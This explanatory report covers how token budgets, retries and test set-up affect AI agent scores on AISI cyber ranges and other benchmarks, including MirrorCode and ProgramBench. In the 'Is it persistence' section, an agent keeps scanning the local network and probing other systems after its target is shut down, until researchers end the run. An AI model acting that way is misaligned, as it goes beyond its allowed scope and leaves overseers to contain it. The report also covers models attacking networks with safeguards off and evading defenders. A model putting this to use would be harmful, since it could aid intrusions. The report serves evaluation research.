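On the six longest tasks in that collection, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more, the effect of a cap depended on the model. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within 2.5 million tokens, so extra persistence could not improve its score. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, but its results on the sixth were unreliable until AISI removed the cap, after which it solved that task every time too.

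### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. At that point, only the newer Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower.

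With only ten attempts each, these rates are imprecise. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so chance could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower results are better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because the older one had not finished that test.

A 30% success rate is already high for someone who can keep trying after a failure. If attempts are independent, five give an 83% chance of at least one complete attack. The cost would not stop many people either. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full 100-million-token attempt cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

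The curves of steps against tokens show the same difference between generations as the study with Irregular. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the curves of old models such as GPT-4o flattened out early, while those of the newest models climbed steeply after the first million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens, so its result of 3 out of 10 depended partly on the budget.

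Doing the early steps efficiently did not guarantee getting far. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. A short test that rewarded efficiency would have ranked GLM-5.2 too high. AISI points out that the curves don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

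### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The older ranges always had one for a persistent agent to find.

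AISI expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time anyone used it. The table shows the results AISI published on 1 December 2026, with median times and costs from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The last column divides the median cost by the median time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost | Cost per hour |
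|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | about $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | about $11 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5% of the time, though twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model never fails.

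The test was in several ways easier than breaking into a real company. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results don't apply to the public versions. The range had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intrusion and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that this gave the models less to navigate but also fewer possible ways in.

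A set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI considers that they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. This weakens any claim that the models can get into a hardened network from outside. The mistake matters less for comparisons with The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, where agents also start inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

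### Persistence or better reasoning

The long runs suggest that persistence may have contributed to the model's success. A typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra lasted nearly two days. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, the model would have failed more than half of them and looked unreliable, although it succeeded every time it was able to finish.

But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, also had the chance to persist and never got through. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the model nearly completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests, so it could keep a long attack going when the testers had planted a route. Its failure on Zero Energy suggests that finding a route nobody had planted took more than that ability. AISI reports that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research" on the range. They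 formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before.

The comparison isn't conclusive. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The length of the task may also have contributed to its failure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model performed worse on tasks that required consistent reasoning over a long period. It also had trouble with hardened targets, and Zero Energy is one.

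The difference between the two Astra models is harder to explain by the amount of work they did. Both succeeded every time, but the newer one typically needed little more than a third of the time and money. The cost per hour was about the same, so it saved money mainly by finishing sooner. Hours and dollars are only rough measures of how much work a model did, because the speed and price of its tokens can change. Even so, the newer model did at least as well with apparently less work, which suggests that the amount of work alone did not decide the outcome.

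Irregular's own tests gave similar results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three collections of challenges. The largest, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less at the same assumed price per token, which suggests that it needed fewer tokens to succeed.

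Retrying still helped the better model. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's collection of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Someone who could use only its first attempt would, on average, succeed in about two thirds as many scenarios as someone who could use all its attempts. On FrontierCyber, neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest category.

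The evidence favours better reasoning as the explanation for the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models. It also shows that a test needs a large budget to detect that reasoning. A model that has to work out a new way into a network will try many ideas that fail, and under a low cap those failures would use up the budget before it reached one that worked. "Sloppy" is therefore a doubtful description of the Astra runs, since a wrong hypothesis can be useful if it rules something out. A run of 43 hours could contain either careful experiments or a lot of aimless repetition.

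### The price of noise

In a real attack, somebody may notice a failed step, a risk that the ranges leave out. When AISI published the first Mythos Preview results, it wrote that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Zero Energy added defensive controls but still had nobody watching, so its results don't show whether the Astra models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network.

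Suppose each noisy action carries a 1% chance that a defender notices and shuts the agent out. An agent that needs 10 such actions to reach its goal would succeed about 90% of the time, one that needs 100 about 37%, and one that needs 300 about 5%. On a range without defenders, all three would get a perfect score.

The available evidence suggests that models are noisy. In March 2026 the NCSC observed that attacks by the models of the time, which were older than Mythos Preview and the Astra models, tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A few months later, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open cyber ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, included host defences. Agents sometimes got past these defences but also left warning signals, and their results varied widely from run to run.

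Irregular's more recent and more specific scores for GPT-6 Astra come from its Atomic Challenges, 22 short tasks in three areas. Average success in simulated network attacks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting weaknesses, and from 51% to 52% in evasion, or avoiding defences. GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22 tasks, which must both have been evasion tasks because it scored 100% in the other two areas.

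The model became much better at breaking into systems without becoming noticeably better at avoiding defences. One would expect this if tests that don't penalise noise overstate progress against a watchful defender. But the evidence is thin, because there are few evasion tasks and a 52% score on separate short challenges doesn't measure the chance of getting through a real network unnoticed. A model that does badly on an evasion challenge might also be quick enough to finish an attack before anyone reacts.

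Speed also matters when a network has defenders. Both Astra models succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so efficiency made no difference to their success counts. But GPT-6 Astra's typical run would give defenders more than 42 hours to notice something, compared with about 15 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An efficiency score could therefore be a good guide to what an agent can do on a monitored network, even if it understates what the agent can do on an unmonitored one.

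Detection would also make it harder to start again. The 83% chance of success in five attempts on The Last Ones is calculated as if each attempt faced the same network in the same condition. A company that has discovered an intruder may block the way in or watch more closely, which would make a second attempt less likely to succeed than the first.

On a poorly defended network, one attack can make the next one easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made on the same system. Even a failed attempt can help the next one if the company only partly repairs the damage. A test that resets the network between attempts leaves out this benefit, so it could underestimate a persistent attacker.

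Setting off alarms therefore does little to hinder an agent if the organisation has nobody to respond to them, and AISI's scores may be about right for such targets. The scores are probably too high for companies with a competent security team, but nobody can say by how much until testers add defenders. RAND recommends adding them, and AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents. The most informative experiment would be to run the same model on the same network with and without a security team, because a lower score on a new range could also mean that the network was harder to break into.

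## How much the test set-up changes the score

AISI's cyber scores depend on its choices about how many tokens to allow, where in the network the agents start and whether anyone is watching. In an elicitation study, researchers test the same model under several set-ups to find out how much such choices affect its score. Early studies mostly looked at ways of improving a model after its main training. More recent ones vary the token budget and the number of tries, so they measure more directly what an agent gains from persistence.

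### Two early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on techniques that improve a finished model. Examples are letting it use a calculator, asking it to reason step by step, and having it write many solutions and choosing one. The results came from different benchmarks, so the researchers converted each of them into a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without the technique would need C′ to reach the same score, the gain is

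C′ / C

A small model called Toolformer, for instance, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On several benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. On those benchmarks, learning to use tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computing would have, and the extra training used only about 0.1% as much computing as the original training.

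Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training, and some were worth more than a 20-fold increase. The technique most like persistence was to have a model write 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and submit the one that a trained verifier rated highest. This was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive. A test that allows one cheap answer per problem would miss this gain, which is a mistake only if the model's users can afford the higher price.

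Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A technique that helps on one benchmark may also do nothing on others, whereas extra training tends to help with everything. They still thought the overall pattern justified a safety buffer, with developers introducing protections before a model reached a dangerous level in tests, because other people could cheaply improve it afterwards.

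Under an example protocol from METR (2024), the test score should likewise represent what a model could do after plausible improvements, not just what it does as delivered. To measure the effect of such improvements, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as writing small programs, repairing servers and answering questions with the help of the web. With a simple scaffold, the model scored 5% before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 30%. METR's own work on prompts, tools and the choice of actions raised this to 38%, though the increase could be due to chance.

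OpenAI's additional training accounted for most of the improvement METR could measure. It raised scores about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. Testers could also lower a score by accident through their choice of scaffold. With the same model, two well-known open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

METR said it might have overestimated the differences, since it had spent only a day or two on the raw model and had picked some groups of tasks because a similar agent sometimes succeeded at them. It said its estimates might also be too low, since it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service and someone with full access might have achieved more. The 2024 result is also a poor guide to persistence, because some later models keep improving for a hundred times as many tokens as those agents could put to use.

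### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested these later models in their June 2026 study. Their main experiment covered three generations of models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model made ten attempts at each of 398 tasks, five with oracle feedback and five without, for a total of nearly 24,000. All the models used the same simple scaffold, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what a more carefully designed set-up would achieve.

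The tasks came from five benchmarks. TerminalBench has jobs to do on a computer's command line, SWE-Bench Pro has changes to make to real software, FrontierMath has expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has specialist questions from many fields. HealthBench has medical conversations, which a language model grades against criteria written by doctors. For cybersecurity, the researchers reused AISI's earlier data from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and from five models on The Last Ones.

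They then measured how much each model's score changed between the largest budget commonly used in published tests of the benchmark and their own, higher cap. The table shows the average gain across the six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Cap in the study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
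| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath figure is weak evidence. The researchers used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is less than one and a half extra problems. These problems are also public, so some may have been in the newer models' training data.

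On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with oracle feedback and 8.3 without. The lower figure is closer to ordinary use, because someone who asks a model a difficult question about chemistry or classics usually has nobody available to check each answer.

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is tiny because the comparison starts from about 16 million tokens, a budget at which agents already achieve nearly all the available improvement. That is the top of the range used in published tests of this benchmark, which the researchers estimate starts at about 473,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which presents results from the same project, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. A test at the bottom of the range could therefore badly underestimate an agent.

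On HealthBench, by contrast, the scores hardly moved even with a token cap 625 times the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help mainly when an agent can do something useful with them, such as running its code, checking a result or trying another approach. A model answering a patient's question has no such opportunity. However, they can't rule out that their scaffold or the automatic grader held the scores down.

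Readers often can't tell how many tokens or attempts a published test allowed. The researchers checked 61 sources that reported results on these five benchmarks, including company announcements, papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 did not report a token limit, and 34 did not report the number of attempts per task.

### Curves that were still rising

To decide whether a model was still improving when it reached the cap, McFadyen and colleagues compared its score at the cap with its score at half the cap:

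growth at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

This is how many percentage points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if it kept improving at the same rate. A curve counted as still rising if that gain was at least 1 point.

By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, three of the five on The Last Ones at 100 million, and all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. But a model needs to gain only about 0.3 points over the second half of its budget to meet the standard, since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3. A model that meets it may be about to solve many more tasks or may have almost stopped improving.

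The two exceptions on The Last Ones were the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, the second version of Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early in the attack, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps, although AISI had found that the first version was still making progress at the same limit. So a flat curve can mean either that a model is too weak for more tokens to help or that it has little left to gain.

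### Submitting again and starting again

The table shows how much resubmitting within an attempt and starting afresh each added to the score at the cap, averaged across the models. The last two columns use the same total number of tokens, so each of the ten short attempts gets a tenth of the long attempt's tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, in points | Success in one long attempt | Success in at least one of ten short attempts |
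|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 41.7% | 60.6% |

Resubmission helped on every benchmark. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 90% of the gain came within the first three or four submissions, and after that the agents mostly repeated themselves. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of the attempts on these three benchmarks ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, 90% of the gain took 12 or 13 submissions.

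Oracle feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, the effect of feedback was too small to distinguish from chance. With feedback, an agent on TerminalBench made its gains by the fifth submission instead of the fourteenth.

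These gains depend on giving an attempt credit if any of its submissions is correct. A model that offers five different diagnoses, one of them right, gets full marks even if it can't tell which one is right. On HealthBench, the models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so counting only the first or last submission lowered their scores more than on any other benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct patch kept it, so a user could have taken the last submission without losing anything. The rule therefore overstates a model's ability most on questions where neither the model nor its user can recognise a right answer. A small pilot suggested that a second language model could often pick a good submission on some of the benchmarks, which would recover much of what is lost by counting only one submission.

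### Newer models gain less from fresh starts

Splitting the token budget into ten attempts helped a lot on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only has to write an answer. Ten short attempts began to score higher than one long attempt at a total budget of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks, an agent has to work in a computer environment before it has anything to submit, and ten short attempts scored higher only when the total budget was close to the cap.

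In METR's 2024 comparison with human experts, agents got their best results from repeated fresh starts. But McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of splitting the budget into separate attempts shrank from older to newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, splitting lowered the scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, because a tenth of the budget was too little for some problems. Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench with ten short attempts than with one long one.

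The newest of these models thus owed more of their success to continuing a single attempt, where they could learn from earlier failures. A test that gave them many short attempts could underestimate them, though it might give an older model its best possible score.

This finding is tentative because it rests on six models, and three of the four cases in which splitting lowered the score come from the 12 FrontierMath problems. Part of the trend may also come from the 100% ceiling on scores. A model that solves 80% of tasks in one attempt can gain at most 20 points from more attempts, whereas one that solves 40% can gain up to 60. The ceiling would explain why the benefit shrinks, but not why splitting sometimes lowers the score.

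The researchers counted what each long attempt had achieved after a tenth of the tokens, instead of running separate short attempts. In a note on measuring agents, METR (2026) points out that one long run can stand in for runs with smaller budgets only if the agent doesn't plan around its budget. An agent that knew it had few tokens might have hurried to a usable answer.

### What improved between generations

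McFadyen and colleagues compared the models' reach, reliability and efficiency on six of the benchmarks, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task.

Newer models had better reach than older ones on all six benchmarks, with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks. On those two and on TerminalBench, most of the improvement was on the harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, but on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam the newer models used about as many tokens per solved task as the older ones.

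The efficiency comparison could be unfair to newer models, since they solve harder tasks and hard tasks use more tokens. The researchers repeated it using only the tasks that every model had solved, and the overall pattern stayed the same. A test of efficiency alone would have shown little or no progress on FrontierMath over the ten months when these models came out, although the later models could solve problems that the earlier ones could not. It would have shown more progress on the capture-the-flag tasks, where newer models were more efficient as well as more capable.

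Average scores hide some declines on individual tasks. According to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task collection. Someone who needs a model for one kind of task therefore can't assume that the latest model is the best one for it.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI then looked for a way to predict how large a token budget a task requires. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, it compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. Using the lowest count removes much of the waste, so it should be closer to the amount of work the task requires.

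The two quantities followed a power law. If T is the human time and b is a constant, then

tokens needed ≈ constant × T^b

AISI estimates the exponent b at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It also says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. These round figures rise faster than that range of b allows. With b = 1, an hour-long task would need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but going from thousands to millions is an increase of several hundred times or more. AISI had not yet published the full analysis when it gave these numbers. The size of the increase is therefore less certain than the fact that longer tasks need more tokens. Individual tasks also vary a good deal around the trend.

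When a test caps the tokens per task, agents run out first on the longest tasks, so the cap hides the successes that would show how long a task they can handle. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per cyber task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, the estimate rose to 14 hours. The trend in these estimates over the preceding year was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

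### Agents that stop early

A large budget makes no difference if the agent doesn't use it. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that agents on two benchmarks of long tasks usually stopped well before their budget ran out. On AutoLab, 65.6% of runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after using about a third of its budget. On FrontierSWE, which allows 20 hours, 77.4% of runs ended early. Some models typically used the whole AutoLab budget, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped at a median of 21% of it.

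Agents tended to stop soon after handing in some work, even if they were still improving it. The odds that an agent would stop fell by more than a third with each doubling of the time since its last improvement. A score from such a run measures both the agent's ability to do the work and its judgement about when the work is good enough.

In an international testing exercise, AI agents sometimes gave up and sometimes persisted uselessly on the same set of tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how government institutes from several countries gave two openly available models, labelled Model E and Model F, ten attempts at each of 119 capture-the-flag tasks. The 40 harder tasks came from the Cybench benchmark and the other 79 from Intercode.

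Model E used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench. Doubling the budget to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. Much of Model E's persistence was repetition. In 28.9% of all its attempts, it took exactly the same action at least three times in a row, and in 55.3%, its written reasoning at some point barely changed from one step to the next.

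Model F reached the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts. It explicitly gave up or stopped making progress in about 40% of its failures on both benchmarks, compared with less than 10% for Model E. One agent wrote that it had tried various approaches and suspected the challenge was too difficult for its current skills.

Model E tended to succeed somewhat more often than Model F. In one comparison on Intercode, their average success rates were 67.5% and 56.5%. This doesn't show that Model E's persistence helped, since both models had stopped gaining from extra tokens before they reached 1 million. Repeating the whole attempt was more promising for anyone who could recognise a success, because on about half of the Intercode tasks each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others.

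Some of Model F's apparent lack of persistence may also have been a reaction to technical faults in the test environment. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults, including missing files and unavailable services, in 40% of its failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's, though the tasks could still be solved by other routes.

### Is it persistence that agents lack?

Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* that agents "tend to lack perseverance". They ran ten models three times each on ten capture-the-flag challenges and gave partial credit for intermediate steps. The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the steps on average. Most progress came in the first 20 actions, after which the agents tended to get lost. Some gave up, some kept repeating failed commands, and some started over several times because they had not saved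 their findings.

Using more tokens did not reliably lead to a better result. MiMo-V2 Flash used 58.1 million tokens per challenge and completed 20% of the steps, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 31.9 million and completed 35%. Grok Code Fast 1 used the fewest, 8.8 million, but completed only 12%. Scoring these models on efficiency instead of progress would have ranked them quite differently.

But the researchers stopped every run after 60 actions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max took 57 on average. Because its runs usually ended at or near the limit, the experiment can't show whether it would have kept going. The researchers also left out the most expensive models. The long runs by OpenAI's Astra models on AISI's hardest cyber range suggest that agents won't always lack persistence, although those models were more capable and also had a much larger budget.

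Al-Kaswan and colleagues also encountered an agent that was too persistent. After they shut down the target machine during one run, the agent went on to scan the local network and probe other systems until the researchers noticed and ended the run.

Lifting a limit can help agents that are still working when they reach it, but it does nothing for those that have already stopped. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their own language model's abilities into a cheap tool that could replace it. The budget ran out in 21 of 60 runs. When the researchers let agents continue past the limit, some improved substantially, but overall the tools still fell short of the original models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared the task complete early in the run, so its poor results had little to do with the budget.

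### When an agent calls a goal impossible

An agent that stops early may have judged correctly that it can't succeed. Kang, Gwon and Park examined such judgements in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (November 2026), a study of two open-weight models, one from DeepSeek and one from Xiaomi's MiMo family. The agents worked on 41 tasks involving known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Automatic checks recorded which of 16 achievements an agent reached on each task.

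Although the agents could take up to 2,000 turns, DeepSeek's model stopped by itself in 96.7% of runs and MiMo in 92.7%. In a separate set of runs, the researchers kept each attempt going after the agent stopped. DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 achievements to 4.90, and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39. Both averages were therefore more than a third lower when the test ended as soon as the agent stopped.

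Extra turns soon became less productive. DeepSeek's model gained an average of 1.57 achievements between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, it was trying to stop on about 42% of its turns. Continuing also helped less on the harder tasks, where it gained 1.20 achievements, compared with 2.44 on the easier ones.

During these longer runs, the agents sometimes wrote that an achievement was impossible. DeepSeek's model later reached the achievement in 10.6% of such cases, compared with 21.8% for the same achievements in runs on the same tasks where it made no such judgement. For MiMo, the figures were 13.7% and 28.7%.

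The judgements were therefore wrong in at least a tenth of cases, but the comparison doesn't prove that they lowered the success rate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may call a goal impossible because it is already stuck. The way they counted also favours runs without a judgement. An agent that succeeds early has no reason to call the goal impossible, so all the quick successes fall into that group, while the other group includes only successes that came after a judgement. The success rates would probably differ somewhat even if the judgements didn't affect what the agent did next.

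### When giving up is sensible

When every token costs money, stopping an attempt can be the right choice even if it occasionally throws away a success. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often waste computing on attempts that can no longer succeed, and that signals inside the model can reveal many of these failures early. AISI expects the same waste to affect the cost per success. With a very small budget, that cost is high because few attempts succeed. It should fall at first as the budget grows, then rise again as the additional tokens go mostly to agents that have made a fatal mistake or are following a fruitless idea.

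*BAGEN* (2026) measured the effect of ending an attempt as soon as the model predicts failure. This cut token use in failed attempts by 28% to 64%, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Stopping attempts early can be worthwhile even if it loses some successes. In an example with invented prices, an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts. Each success costs $5, and each failure costs $10 because the agent keeps trying for longer. The total is $900, or $45 per success. If early stopping cuts the cost of failures by 40% but loses three successes, the total falls to at most $580, or about $34 for each of the remaining 17 successes. The savings would pay for at least 55 more attempts, which would produce about nine more successes at the same rate.

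This assumes that all successes are equally valuable. If the three lost successes were the only ones on the hardest tasks, repeating the easier tasks would not replace them. A company with a long list of ordinary bugs would probably want the agent to give up early, while a tester checking whether a model can ever do something dangerous would want it to continue.

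## Rebuilding whole programs: MirrorCode and ProgramBench

In spring 2026 two research teams published tests of whether AI agents can rebuild a whole program. The agent can run the original program but can't read its code, and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. Neither score depends on how many mistakes the agent makes or how ugly its code is. Both tests should therefore suit a sloppy but persistent agent, but their results were very different.

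METR funded the first test, MirrorCode, and developed it with the research organisation Epoch AI (Rein, 2026). Rein's *MirrorCode* announced the first results in April. The result that drew most attention was for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, the agent cost about $0.40 to $3 for each hour the engineer would need.

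In May, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) reported that none of nine models, including Opus 4.7, had fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs they attempted.

### What the agents had to work with

MirrorCode and ProgramBench both used open-source command-line programs. Both blocked internet access, gave the agent the program's documentation, and used simple scaffolds. Their other test conditions differed considerably.

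| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
| Feedback during the work | A tool that scores the code on the visible tests | None from the tests |
| Needed to pass | Every test | Every test |
| Token limit | 1 billion for most programs; 10 billion on the leaderboard | None stated |
| Other limits | None at first; 7 days on the leaderboard | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
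| Programming language | Set by the testers | The agent's choice |

A MirrorCode agent can run the scoring tool, see that its program fails some of the visible tests, and keep working. About a third of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it can't pass by storing the right answers. A ProgramBench agent can also check its work by running the original program and its own version on the same input, but it has to think of the inputs itself.

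Yang and colleagues had another AI agent, which could read the original source code, write most of the ProgramBench tests. It kept adding tests for parts of the program it had not yet covered, and the typical program ended up with 770 tests. One test for the compression program zstd changes a single byte in a compressed file and checks that the rebuilt program detects the damage. On average, the tests ran about 80% of a program's lines of code, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests.

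The budgets also differed widely. MirrorCode's leaderboard allows a hundred times as many tokens as AISI allowed on its cyber ranges. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive model, cost $27.09. ProgramBench's six-hour limit would have stopped any agent from working on a task for as long as Opus 4.7 worked on gotree.

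### The scores

When Epoch AI published the full version of MirrorCode, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs, such as one that generates identification codes. None of them rebuilt any of the large ones, so the 19-day attempt presumably failed too. The leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%.

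These percentages don't apply to the current leaderboard, which Epoch AI runs under different rules. Epoch leaves out the small programs, allows more tokens, and has each model write every program three times in each of two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada.

All nine models scored zero on ProgramBench. Yang and colleagues therefore also counted the programs that passed at least 95% of their tests. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that level on 3% of the programs, Opus 4.6 on 2.5%, and Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models did not reach it on any program.

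About a week after the release, GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a ProgramBench task, as John Yang recounts in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026). It rebuilt cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling green characters, entirely in Python, although the original is in another language. That raised the top score to 1 program out of 200. But the cmatrix tests barely check the animation, according to nickcheng0921's *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), so even a poor copy might pass.

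Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that refuse certain requests or pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened 100% of the time on ProgramBench. A ProgramBench score listed under Fable 5's name would therefore measure little of Fable 5's own ability.

### One failed test out of 2,001

The gotree result is a failure under MirrorCode's rule. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed only an unusual case of a rarely used command for handling dates. Epoch AI considers them near-perfect, but they count the same in the solve rate as a program that does nothing.

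An all-or-nothing rule gets harder to satisfy as the number of tests grows. The calculation is the same as for pass^k, with tests in place of attempts. If errors are independent, a program with a 99.9% chance of passing each test has a 46% chance of passing all of 770 tests. The chance falls to 14% for gotree's 2,001 tests and to practically zero for 14,645, the most for any ProgramBench program. Real errors are not independent, because one bug often breaks several tests, so a perfect score is somewhat more likely than calculated here. Adding tests still makes it less likely.

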